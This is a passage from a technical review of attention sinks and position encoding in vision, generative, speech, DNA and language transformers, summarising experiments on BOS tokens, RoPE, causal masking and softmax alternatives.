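| SigLIP | Four patches in the bottom left corner | 353 | Grid |
| CLIP | CLS token, and a few patches in the middle layers | 110 | Content, for the patches |
| DiT, an image generator | Weak sinks that come and go | 3.7 | No stable location |

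For DINOv2, the study goes beyond averaging and shifting by swapping the position embeddings of corner and central cells. The swap lowered the corner cells' attention score from 80.3 to 1.7 and raised the central cells' score from 1.0 to 79.8. The long vectors moved as well. Setting all the position embeddings to zero removed the sinks. The swap is the strongest causal evidence in any of these models for a sink set by grid position, because the pictures stayed the same and only the embeddings changed places.

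The study also describes how position embeddings lead to sinks. The four corner embeddings point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.68 among the other cells. Image content dilutes this shared direction, but early layers attend to the corner cells repeatedly, and by layer 8 the direction is strong again. That layer's feed-forward network then makes the four vectors about 52 times longer. Blocking attention to the corner cells in the first four layers prevented 98% of this growth. Other developers updated every parameter of DINOv2 when they retrained it to estimate depth, but the resulting model, Depth Anything V2, has its sinks in exactly the same cells.

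In both this DINOv2 model and OpenCLIP-B/16, a feed-forward network creates the long vectors. In DINOv2, a direction that comes from the corner's position embedding triggers this network, while in OpenCLIP the trigger seems to be something about the patch's content.

Two studies conflict on the lengths of token vectors. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the lengths of the final vectors in base-size DINOv2 form a narrow, symmetric distribution with almost no tail. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports a length of about 452 for the corner tokens and 15 for central ones. Those numbers seem to come from layer 9, not the end of the model, which may partly explain the conflict, but the same study describes the sinks as stable through the final layers. Until someone measures both in the same run, it's safer to rely on the attention results than on the lengths.

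The corner positions found in the base model may not carry over to larger models, where the evidence above points mainly to background patches. Both kinds of token may occur together. In layer-by-layer maps of DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues noticed a single token in the upper left corner with an unusually long key around blocks 19 and 20.

Something about training must contribute to the differences between families, although the study attributes them to architecture, not the training objective. Its explanation is that SigLIP has to use patches as sinks because it has no CLS token. But DINOv2 has a CLS token and still uses corner patches. According to the study, DINOv2 also shares its base-size design with CLIP, whose patch sinks depend on the image.

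Image generators fit neither description well. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined FLUX.1, which turns noise into a picture over many steps without a causal mask. The bottom left corner of the image was among the five strongest sinks in 18.33% of the heads, but the strongest in only 3.04%. During generation, the strongest sink stayed the same from one step to the next in 79% of cases, and across a whole stage in 61%. Its position varied widely in 6.8% of heads with short prompts, and in 92.2% with a set of longer, denser prompts. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first position in the sequence was the strongest sink in Stable Diffusion 3 less than 0.1% of the time, so researchers who apply the first-token rule from language models will look in the wrong place.

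### PVT-b2 and Swin-S

When Baxevanakis and colleagues ran their position probe on PVT-b2, it correctly predicted the positions of 37.84% of ordinary tokens and all high-norm tokens. At first, this looks like strong evidence that the high-norm tokens sit in a fixed location.

The probe could reach 100% in two ways. High-norm tokens could appear all over the grid and each encode its own position very clearly, or they could always appear in the same cell, so that the probe only has to learn to match long vectors to that cell. The second is possible because PVT-b2's final grid has 7 × 7 cells and the study counts the top 2% of tokens as high-norm, which is 0.98 tokens per image.

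Appendix B.2 of the study favours the first explanation and attributes the high-norm tokens' accuracy to PVT's convolutions, which combine neighbouring cells and so preserve spatial relationships. But the convolutions act on every token, and accuracy is only 37.84% for ordinary tokens, so they can't explain why the high-norm ones do better. Accuracy also rises as the cutoff narrows from the top 50% of tokens to the top 2%, and the appendix concludes that longer vectors contain more information about position. The curve would look the same if the highest-norm tokens always sat in one cell, since a looser cutoff lets in more tokens from other cells.

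The study doesn't report which cells the high-norm tokens occupy, so the 100% figure neither shows nor rules out that they always fall in the same cell. Counting how many fall in each cell would answer the question.

The evidence from Swin-S is clearer and points the other way, to high-norm tokens whose positions vary between inputs. The probe located 13.38% of these tokens and 19.44% of the ordinary ones, but it should locate close to 100% of the high-norm tokens if they always fell in one cell. In the feature maps, they cluster on meaningful regions of the picture. Swin-S uses a relative position bias, so it has no vector for each cell that could distinguish a corner from the start. This fits the idea that fixed cells come from absolute position embeddings, but PVT-b2 and Swin-S differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish it.

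### Speech, time series and DNA

There is little evidence outside vision. Some of the speech results come from models with a causal mask, so they belong with the first-token effect. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) shows a head in the decoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser, that puts most of its attention on a fixed marker in the prompt. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) finds sinks at the first token and at other markers with little meaning.

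For time series, *FLUID* (2026) argues that early observations can attract attention whether or not they matter. Its remedy reduced attention to the initial positions only from 0.255 to 0.249, which is too small a change to be strong evidence. Early observations may also be informative, and we could only distinguish the two explanations by shifting the series.

In the most relevant case, *TF-EPI*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict whether an enhancer and a promoter, two kinds of DNA that help control genes, interact. The input is a CLS token, the enhancer split into overlapping six-letter pieces, a separator token at position 2,996, and then the promoter. For each cell type, they averaged the last layer's attention over all the training examples. Most of the averaged maps had strong vertical lines around the separator, meaning tokens throughout the sequence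 attended there. The ends of the enhancers and promoters also stood out.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the separator helps with classification and that the model uses information from distant regions. But a marker that is identical in every input is also a natural place for a sink, as is the end of a sequence. They did the averaging half of the test but not the shifting half.

Shifting the inputs matters even more here than it does for photographs. The team cut every promoter sequence to include 1,500 letters before the point where the gene's transcription starts and 500 after it. Real biological signals therefore also tend to sit at the same positions in every input, and in an average they look the same as a sink. Cutting the sequences 200 letters earlier would move these signals by 200 positions but leave the ends and the separator in place.

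## Why does the first token of a text draw so much attention?

The first token of a text usually differs from the rest in three ways. It is often the BOS token, a fixed marker that many language models put before every text. It has the first position index, and the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Any of these could make it an attention sink. They occur together in ordinary text, so researchers have separated them by moving the marker, changing the index and editing the attention weights.

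### Moving the BOS token

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16 in 100 texts of 64 tokens. Like Gu and colleagues, they measured the share of a model's heads in which a position receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

| Model | First position, BOS in place | First position, BOS moved | Position 16, BOS in place | Position 16, BOS moved |
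|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.21% | 91.78% | 0.01% | 75.97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.79% | 88.56% | 0.00% | 43.12% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98.33% | 16.75% | 0.00% | 63.76% |

When the BOS token was moved from the front of the text, it became a sink at its new position in all three models. In the two Llama models, the ordinary token that replaced it at the front was also a sink in about nine heads out of ten, so both the BOS token and the first position matter in those models. In Mistral, the first position lost most of its attention.

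Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) concluded instead, in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, that the sink depends on the token. They used 256-token texts and measured the average attention a position receives in the strongest head. When they moved the BOS token eight places later in Llama-3.2-1B, it received 0.92. When they replaced it with a random uncommon token, the first position received less than 0.05, compared with about 0.02 if attention were even.

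Their own data don't fully support that conclusion. After they moved the BOS token, the ordinary token at the front still received 0.59. The main conflict is over the random token, because Kiya and colleagues found a first-token sink in 92.18% of the heads of Llama-3.2-3B without a BOS token.

In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the BOS token from the same Llama-3.2-1B, and the share of heads with a first-token sink fell only from 90.32% to 79.49%, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference in results. The choice of measure is also unlikely to explain it. If the strongest head in a layer gives a token less than 0.05 of its attention, no head in that layer can pass the 0.3 threshold, so both measures should show the sink disappearing. Text length probably matters little, since *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and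 colleagues, 2025) found first-token sinks in 65% of heads on texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, in a small model trained without a BOS token.

Even uncommon tokens seem to work as sinks when they come first. Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B texts made entirely of random tokens and found a first-token sink in 91.23% of heads. Ruscio and colleagues put random tokens from the same frequency range at the front of 300 prompts for Qwen-2.5-3B, a model without a BOS token. The identity of that first token explained 91% of the variation in the main component of one head's output at token 64, so the head was evidently still reading from the first position.

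The choice of layer may partly explain the result for Llama-3.2-1B. Peng and colleagues found that removing the BOS token from Llama models weakens the sink only in the first two layers, so a measurement in those layers would exaggerate the token's importance. But the choice of layer wouldn't explain why an ordinary token at the front got 0.59 and an uncommon one less than 0.05. The result remains unexplained, and the obvious next step is to apply both measures to every layer of that model with many different first tokens.

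Mistral-7B-v0.3 seems to depend on the BOS token. Kiya and colleagues found a first-token sink in 3.43% of its heads without that token, and Peng and colleagues found one in 1.87%. Ruscio and colleagues reported 0.27 for the normal text and "below 0.40" for the random token, which doesn't demonstrate a drop. Gu and colleagues found a first-token sink in 75.21% of heads in a Mistral-7B model on random tokens, so releases of the model may differ.

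Peng and colleagues suggest that the model never developed a sink based on position because it used sliding window attention, which lets each token attend to only a limited stretch of earlier text. During training, the BOS token would often have been outside that window. They didn't test this explanation, but Gu and colleagues trained small models with window attention, and the first token of the text still became a sink unless the window was small.

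The sink may also depend on how training used the BOS token. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts arranged in different ways. When every training sequence began with a BOS token, removing it at inference lowered the share of heads with a first-token sink from 90.84% to 0.05%. When the token instead marked the start of each document, and tokens could attend only within their own document, removing it lowered the share from 83.33% to 50.24%. A model trained with the same first token every time can rely on that token to find the start and need not learn another way.

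This fits Mistral's attention sink but not its predictions. In the model trained with a BOS token always in first position, removing that token raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. In Mistral, Peng and colleagues found that removing it slightly lowered the loss, from 2.44 to 2.39.

### Changing the position index

The remaining tests by Kiya and colleagues use texts without a BOS token, which leaves the position index and the causal mask as possible explanations. All five models use RoPE, so the team gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position and changed nothing else. If the sink depended on the first token's original rotation, it should have largely disappeared.

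The share of heads with a first-token sink fell only slightly in Llama-3.2-3B, from 92.18% to 91.33%, and in Qwen2-7B, from 81.73% to 79.31%. It changed about as little in Llama 2 7B and Pythia-1B, but rose from 3.43% to 15.25% in Mistral. The test covers only the key, so it doesn't rule out some contribution from the rotation of the queries.

Training experiments point the same way. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with five kinds of position encoding, and one with none. All six developed a first-token sink, in 18.18% of heads with RoPE and 20.35% with no position encoding. A model without any position encoding can still single out the first token because the causal mask treats it differently. (The mask also lets absolute position leak into RoPE models.)

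### Making a later token attend only to itself

If the mask makes the first token a sink, a later token should also become one when it can attend only to itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 2 7B in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They prevented token 10 from attending to any earlier token but left the mask unchanged for later tokens, and token 10 became a new sink.

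Kiya and colleagues repeated the test on five models, with token 16. In every layer, they set the token's attention to itself to 1 and its attention to all other tokens to 0.

| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73% | 83.97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12% | 74.24% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.73% | 15.09% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 50.85% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00% | 47.03% |

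The effect also appeared at positions 8 and 32, so it isn't specific to position 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token was still a sink in 87.85% of heads, and the two sinks shared the attention. With a stricter threshold of 0.5, token 16 counted as a sink in only 1.20% of heads, as one would expect when two tokens split attention that sums to one.

Making the change in only three early layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, while making it in only three middle or late layers did almost nothing.

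### Unmixed value vectors

A token that attends only to itself also has an unusual output, because it is the token's own value vector rather than an average of several. Kiya and colleagues suspected that this unmixed output creates the sink, and they needed a way to produce such an output without forcing the attention weights.

They used texts that repeat a single token. In a RoPE model without a BOS token, all the value vectors $v_j$ in such a text equal the same vector $v$, so the output is

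$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j = v\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} = v .$$

A token's output is unmixed no matter how it spreads its attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position then developed the very large coordinates that normally mark the first token. No position met the 0.3 threshold for a sink, because all positions attracted attention equally.

Gu and colleagues had already seen first-token sinks disappear on repeated tokens in Llama and Mistral models. In GPT-2 XL, 62.28% of heads kept their sinks. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token at the input, so repeated tokens have different representations inside the model.

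Kiya and colleagues then put one different token into the repeated text. If it comes third, for example, the first two outputs are still unmixed, while later tokens can average two different value vectors. If unmixed outputs attract attention, the sinks should appear before the different token, or at the first position when the different token comes first.

That happened in Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B. Depending on where the different token was, the first token was a sink in 68% to 80% of heads in the two Llama models and 42% to 55% in Qwen2. When the different token came third, almost no head gave the first token more than half of its attention, which makes sense if the first two tokens were sharing that attention.

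The effect was weak in Mistral, at 7% to 16%, and almost absent in Pythia-1B, at 0.6% or less. Pythia's result is harder to explain because the model had responded strongly when token 16 could attend only to itself. Texts of one repeated word are very unlike anything in training, which may explain the weak results, but the evidence for unmixed value vectors is clear in only three of the five models.

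Li and colleagues looked at what it is about an unmixed output that matters. In Llama 2 7B, they took token 10's ordinary output $o$ and the average output $\mu$ and replaced $o$ with

$$o' = \mu + \lambda(o-\mu).$$

This multiplies the token's difference from the average by $\lambda$. Larger values of $\lambda$ turned token 10 into a strong sink, but multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not. The output's difference from the average seems to matter more than its norm.

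Training can still move the sink. When Gu and colleagues put a fixed token second or third in every training text, that token became the sink instead of the first one. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same result for a fixed token in second place, but the first token became the sink again when the fixed token was about 16 or more places from the start. A sink near the front has a practical advantage because nearly every other token can attend to it.

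### From the first token to a sink

As described above, the first token's vector in every layer depends only on which token it is. If $N$ is normalisation and $F$ the feed-forward network, one layer computes

$$u = x_1^{\ell} + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\,N(x_1^{\ell}), \qquad x_1^{\ell+1} = u + F(N(u)).$$

No other token appears in these equations. RoPE can't change this, because it affects only the score behind a weight that is always 1.

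Ruscio and colleagues checked this with eight prompts that began with the BOS token. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral, the first token's vector was identical across prompts in every layer they measured. In Llama, its length grew from 1.13 at the input to 594 by layer 5, about 14 times that of a typical token's vector, and stayed there for most of the network. These measurements don't show what this kind of sink passes on.

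Peng and colleagues describe how Llama models turn this token into a sink within two layers, even without a BOS token. The process starts with the first layer's attention, where averaging shortens the outputs of the other tokens. They model value vectors as having length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common direction, but otherwise pointing randomly. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, the expected squared length of its output is

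$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i p_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The first token gives itself a weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a token that attends evenly to 64 tokens has an output of length 0.61.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 after 64 more tokens. But in Llama-3.2-1B, it is 1.04 for the first token and 1.03 for the second, so length alone could hardly distinguish them. The scaling test by Li and colleagues is also evidence against length as the signal. Direction is a better candidate, and Peng and colleagues report that the first token's vector already points in a fairly stable direction after the first layer.

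The feed-forward networks then amplify the difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, show that for certain coordinates $k$, the network's output is approximately

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Doubling the match with $s$ makes the output four times as large, so a moderate difference between tokens becomes an extreme one. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$ and therefore become large together, in almost fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second layer, where Li and colleagues traced much of it to a few neurons that respond strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others.

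From then on, a few huge coordinates dominate the first token's vector. Normalisation removes the vector's extra length but keeps its direction, so later layers compute nearly the same key for the first token, whatever that token is. The key is short, but Gu and colleagues found that other tokens' queries point in a similar enough direction to give it a high score.

Peng and colleagues' best evidence for this account is a layer-by-layer measurement of the sink. Removing the BOS token from Llama-3.2-3B's input lowered the overall share of heads with a first-token sink from 96.14% to 89.78%, but from the third layer on, the share barely changed (96.71% with the token and 96.69% without it).

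The details vary by model. Sun and colleagues report that in Qwen3 8B the amplification happens in the seventh layer. They also found that a different arrangement of normalisation can suppress the huge coordinates while leaving the sinks in place, so these coordinates often produce sinks but are not necessary for them.

### A different route in GPT-2

GPT-2 has learned position vectors, and it adds learned constants, or biases, to its queries and keys. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, start by expanding the attention score with the query bias $b_Q$ and the key bias $b_K$:

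$$(W_Qx_i+b_Q)\cdot(W_Kx_j+b_K) = W_Qx_i\cdot W_Kx_j + W_Qx_i\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot W_Kx_j + b_Q\cdot b_K .$$

The term $b_Q\cdot W_Kx_j$ depends only on token $j$, the one receiving attention, so it shifts that token's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. It is exceptionally large for the first token.

The first token draws so much attention because the first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into a signal with three very large coordinates. In nearly every layer, the query bias and key weights give those coordinates the most weight. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this mechanism in the smallest GPT-2, using 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code. Normally, 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a sample went to the first token.

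| Change to the model | First-token attention that remained |
|---|---|
| Zero the first token's word vector but keep its position vector | 99.7% |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 3.0% |
| Swap the first two tokens' position signals after the first feed-forward network | 6.2% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 50.3% |
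| Zero the key weights for the three enormous coordinates | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 100.0% |

In GPT-2, the first token draws so much attention mainly because of its position encoding, and the identity of the token hardly matters. The causal mask alone doesn't explain the effect, because when the first token is given the second position vector, it still attends only to itself but loses nearly all of the extra attention it draws.

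Models can form a sink in different ways, so this doesn't contradict the RoPE results. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues' model without position encoding had a sink too. Ran-Milo and colleagues also cite a study that found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks. Removing a part from a trained GPT-2 breaks the circuit it learned, but a model that never had that part can learn a different circuit. Even in GPT-2, some of the sink remains when the query bias or the key weights are removed, so the account is incomplete.

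### Why training might favour a sink

The circuits explain how a model makes a sink but not why so many models learn to make one. One explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, so the weights need not sum to one. In their small models, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 18.18% to 0.44%. When they kept the sigmoid but made the weights sum to one again, the share was 30.24%.

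The result held for models with a billion parameters. The share was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with the sigmoid, and the loss was nearly the same, at 3.07 and 3.10. Another test with softmax added a learned key with a value vector of zero to every head. That key became a sink in 73.34% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink added to the language model absorbed a lot of attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design omits the learned sink.

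Li and colleagues interpret the sigmoid result differently. Weights that sum to one also make each output an average, and averaging makes the first token's output stand out, so removing the constraint removes both the need for a sink and the signal that identifies the first token. They tried to isolate the signal by keeping softmax and rescaling each head's output to a standard size, which also suppressed the sinks. But rescaling would also enlarge a near-zero output, so a head could no longer keep its output small by attending to a token with a tiny value vector. Neither experiment fully separates the two explanations.

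Sinks may also form without softmax. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applied a version of the sink measure to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which passes information along in a running state instead of using softmax attention. The first token again scored highest, especially in the last layers. These scores aren't ordinary attention weights, so the resemblance to attention sinks in transformers may be weaker than it appears.

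Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer averages information from many tokens, and after enough layers their vectors could become hard to tell apart. They put an upper limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)}\bar\alpha^{(2)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)} .$$

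$C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention for one step of the path, summed over heads, plus a term for the token's own residual stream. The first token receives nothing from later tokens, so no path from a later token can pass through it. Attention to the first token therefore leaves less attention for the paths that spread a change.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention to the first token limits how much information mixes between tokens. The paper tests this in Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and following the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further without the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. That fits the theory, but a model can also malfunction when a token it expects is missing, as the paper's own training runs show, and the malfunction could make the model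 more sensitive to the changed word for other reasons.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in those trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token sequences and many in those trained on 2,048-token sequences. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the BOS token more than 80% of their attention rose from 45.97% in the 8B model to 78.29% in the 405B model. Sun and colleagues also find that the length of training texts matters, but they think sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words, an explanation that also fits the correlation with length.

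A model can apparently get the benefit of a sink, whatever it is, without forming one. Peng and colleagues trained billion-parameter models in which the first token's vector used separate coordinates from all the others, which made the sink form earlier. They compared these models with ones that use gated attention, where a learned gate can turn down a head's output directly. In one set of runs, 71.27% of heads had a first-token sink with separate coordinates, compared with 0.51% with gates. Both designs improved on the standard transformer's average test score of 52.26 by about the same amount, scoring 54.60 with separate coordinates and 54.55 with gates.

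## How does the choice of position encoding change where position is kept?

The choice of position encoding strongly affects how a model represents position, but it has much less effect on whether a language model forms sinks. GPT-2's sink depends on its first position vector, and the fixed cells in SigLIP and base-size DINOv2 depend on theirs. Relative encodings have no such vectors, but a model can still form a sink without them. A model can also have information about position without having a sink at any particular position.

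The most detailed evidence for images comes from Mannes and colleagues, who studied ViTs with absolute encoding, ViTs with RoPE and one model with both. All the models were small or base-size and divided each image into 14 × 14 patches.

### Separating position from content

If a model represents where its patches are, patches that are close together should have similar vectors. Mannes and colleagues turn this idea into a score. For every pair of patches $a$ and $b$, they compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors and the distance between the patches, counted in steps along rows $r$ and columns $c$. The score is the rank correlation between similarity and closeness:

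$$\mathrm{SSDC} = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(\cos(x_a, x_b),\; -|r_a-r_b|-|c_a-c_b|\big).$$

It is near 1 if closer patches are consistently more similar, and near 0 if distance makes no difference.

Neighbouring patches often look alike, so the score would be above zero even in a model with no information about position. To remove this effect, the team shuffles the patches just after the model turns them into vectors, but leaves each grid slot's position signal in place. Neighbouring slots then no longer tend to hold similar content, so any remaining link between similarity and distance must come from position.

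The similarity score and a linear probe can give opposite results. In a ViT trained on labelled images, the team shuffled the position vectors so that each slot got a fixed vector belonging to another slot. A probe still identified the slots with 100% accuracy, but the similarity score fell from 0.76 to 0.01, and the model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.2% to 28.5%. The model still had information that distinguished the positions, but it had lost the information about which ones were neighbours.

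### Absolute encoding: about 20 features

The models with absolute encoding have the grid structure from the start. In the supervised ViT, the similarity score reaches 93% of its peak after two layers. Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder at that depth, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list of 3,840. They then looked for features active mainly in certain rows or columns.

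The team found 20 position features in the supervised ViT and between 18 and 24 in each of the other three models. In the supervised ViT, 18 of the 20 each cover a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns, and the bands tile the grid in order. One row feature and one column feature together give a patch's approximate coordinates. The bands stayed in place when the team shuffled the patches.

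Setting all 20 features to zero lowered the accuracy of a probe for exact position to 22.9%, compared with 99.1% after zeroing 20 random features. Zeroing only the row features made rows much harder to read but barely affected columns, and zeroing only the column features did the reverse. The lost information did not return in later layers.

To test whether the classifier uses these features, the team swapped them between patches without changing the pixels. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the three models that have a classification head.

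| Change to the position features | Supervised ViT | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Swap with the same patch of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Swap with another patch of the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Set to zero | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Zero equally active features unrelated to position | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |

Replacing the features with those from the same patch of another image barely reduced performance, because they still carried the right position. Taking them from a different patch of the same image reduced it by a further 24 to 31 points. Wrong positions did more damage than missing ones. In one example, the prediction changed from a coffee pot to a water jug.

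These features do not hold all the information about position. The autoencoder reconstructs vectors imperfectly, and when the team added the missing part back while keeping the features at zero, a probe could again read a patch's exact position 57% to 93% of the time. The similarity score stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.25. So the 20 or so features account for most of the grid structure, but other directions in the residual stream still identify individual slots.

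Position information does not always last through the network. In the supervised ViT, a probe can read exact position perfectly after two layers but only 8.1% of the time after eleven. In SAM, another ViT with absolute encoding, the figure after eleven layers is still 91.3%. A position vector added at the input can reach every later layer, but how much of it survives depends on training.

### RoPE: position recomputed in every layer

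Because these RoPE models use separate rotations for rows and columns, Mannes and colleagues could switch off either kind exactly. In the base-size RoPE model from Heo's team, removing all row rotations lowered a row probe's accuracy after four layers from 65.5% to 7.8%, close to the 7.1% expected from guessing. The column probe's accuracy stayed at about 63%.

The similarity score starts near zero in RoPE models and rises over the first few layers. The team also found no features in these models as closely tied to rows or columns as those in the absolute models. This second finding is weak evidence on its own, because the autoencoder distorted the RoPE models' vectors much more.

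A better test is to remove position early and see whether it returns. The team switched off every rotation in the first six layers and left the rest on. They then put the similarity score on a scale where 0 is the model with no rotations at all and 1 is the intact model:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{intact} - \text{floor}}.$$

After five layers with rotations turned back on, the four RoPE models had recovered between 50% of the structure (DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2) and 71% (the base-size model from Heo's team).

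Recovery looks less complete when a probe measures it. The team repeated the test with only the row rotations or only the column rotations missing from the early layers, and the probe's accuracy on the missing coordinate returned to 21% to 47% of its normal level, on the same kind of scale. Later layers seem better at restoring information about which patches are near each other than about exactly where each one is.

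Particular heads do much of this rebuilding, and most of them restore mainly rows or mainly columns. In the base-size model, removing the rotations from the most important head lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points when the early layers had already lost theirs, but by only 0.5 points when the rest of the model was intact. This head therefore matters mostly when the early layers lack rotations, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it normally relies on.

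Most of the models differ in training as well as in encoding, but one pair shares a training recipe and has almost the same accuracy (84.6%). DeiT-III, the model in this pair with absolute position encoding, has a similarity score of 0.57 before the first layer, compared with 0.03 for the RoPE model. Removing DeiT-III's position vectors keeps the score at 0.011 or less throughout the model, so later layers do not rebuild the position information. This is the best evidence that the encoding itself causes the difference, although it comes from only one pair.

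Both processes appear in the model that uses the two encodings together. Without its rotations, the model keeps nearly all its grid structure through the first six layers and then loses most of it. If its position vectors are removed instead, it starts with no grid structure but builds up almost the normal amount by the last layer.

Removing the rotations from this model slightly raised a probe's accuracy at reading exact position after four layers, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The residual stream still contained position information, but it couldn't replace the rotations that the model had learned to use.

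### The edge of the picture

A probe can read a patch's absolute row from a RoPE model because the image has edges, even though position affects the attention scores only through the offsets between patches.

Suppose a head's score depends only on how many rows apart two patches are, through some function $f$. Looking at rows alone, a patch in row $r$ then has the softmax denominator

$$Z_r = \sum_{s=1}^{14} e^{f(s-r)}.$$

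The function is the same everywhere, but the available offsets depend on the patch's row, because there is nothing above row 1. If $f(s-r) = -|s-r|$, which favours nearby rows, a patch puts 63% of its attention on its own row when it is in row 1, 51% in row 2, 48% in row 3 and 46% in row 7. The edge row is easy to identify, but rows near the middle are almost impossible to tell apart. A head that prefers patches above to patches below would also distinguish the top edge from the bottom one.

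Mannes and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. After four layers, probes identified a patch's row or column with 95% to 100% accuracy at the edge, compared with 14% to 56% at the centre. Accuracy fell steadily from the edge to the centre.

The CLS token and any registers could also provide absolute position, because the models don't rotate them. The score between a rotated patch and an unrotated token depends on the patch's position, since the token has no angle to subtract. When the team stopped patches from attending to these extra tokens, accuracy at the edge was still 72% to 91%, so the edge provides position without them.

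The extra tokens matter more than that result alone suggests. Blocking attention to them more than halved the accuracy of the exact-position probe in all four models. In DINOv3, which has four registers, accuracy fell from 31.9% to 5.5%, and the similarity score fell from 0.95 to 0.19. Blocking this attention may disturb the models in other ways, but the registers in DINOv3 evidently help the model represent each patch's position. The registers could do this without storing anything about the picture.

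### The causal mask as an anchor

Language models with a causal mask have an even simpler source of absolute position. Number the tokens from 0 and suppose that all attention scores are equal. Token $i$ can attend to $i+1$ tokens, itself included, so each of them gets a weight of

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i+1}.$$

For $i=0$ the weight is 1, for $i=9$ it is 0.1, and for $i=99$ it is 0.01. The weights depend on the position even though the scores contain no information about it. Without the mask, every token in a 100-token text would give every other token a weight of 0.01, regardless of their positions. The signal is strongest near the start, since moving from position 0 to position 1 halves the weight, while moving from 99 to 100 changes it only from 0.01 to 0.0099.

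The weights have to affect the head's output before later layers can use them. In the repeated-token texts described above, they don't, because a RoPE model gives every token the same output. Gu and colleagues proved that the same is true with the other relative encodings they considered and with no position encoding. At least one token has to be different. If the first token has the value vector $u$ and the others have $v$, then

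$$o_i = v + \frac{u-v}{i+1},$$

and the output changes steadily with position. A BOS token suits this purpose well because it is the same in every text.

Repeated text is therefore a poor test of whether relative encodings put position into the residual stream. *Attention Needs to Focus* ran this test on five language models and found, as Gu and colleagues had, that the sink remains in GPT-2 but disappears in Llama 2. It also disappears in Bloom, which uses a different relative encoding. The paper concludes that relative encodings affect attention weights but do not put position into vectors that can carry it from layer to layer. That holds for repeated tokens, but in ordinary text the tokens differ, and the mask can put position into the vectors.

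One model in that comparison, GPT-OSS, kept its sink on repeated tokens despite using a relative encoding. It adds a learned term $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens no longer sum to one. With equal scores $s$, their total is

$$\frac{(i+1)e^{s}}{e^{b}+(i+1)e^{s}}.$$

If $b=s$, the total is 0.5 at position 0, 0.91 at position 9 and 0.99 at position 99. The length of the output vector increases with position even when every token is the same, which is enough to tell positions apart.

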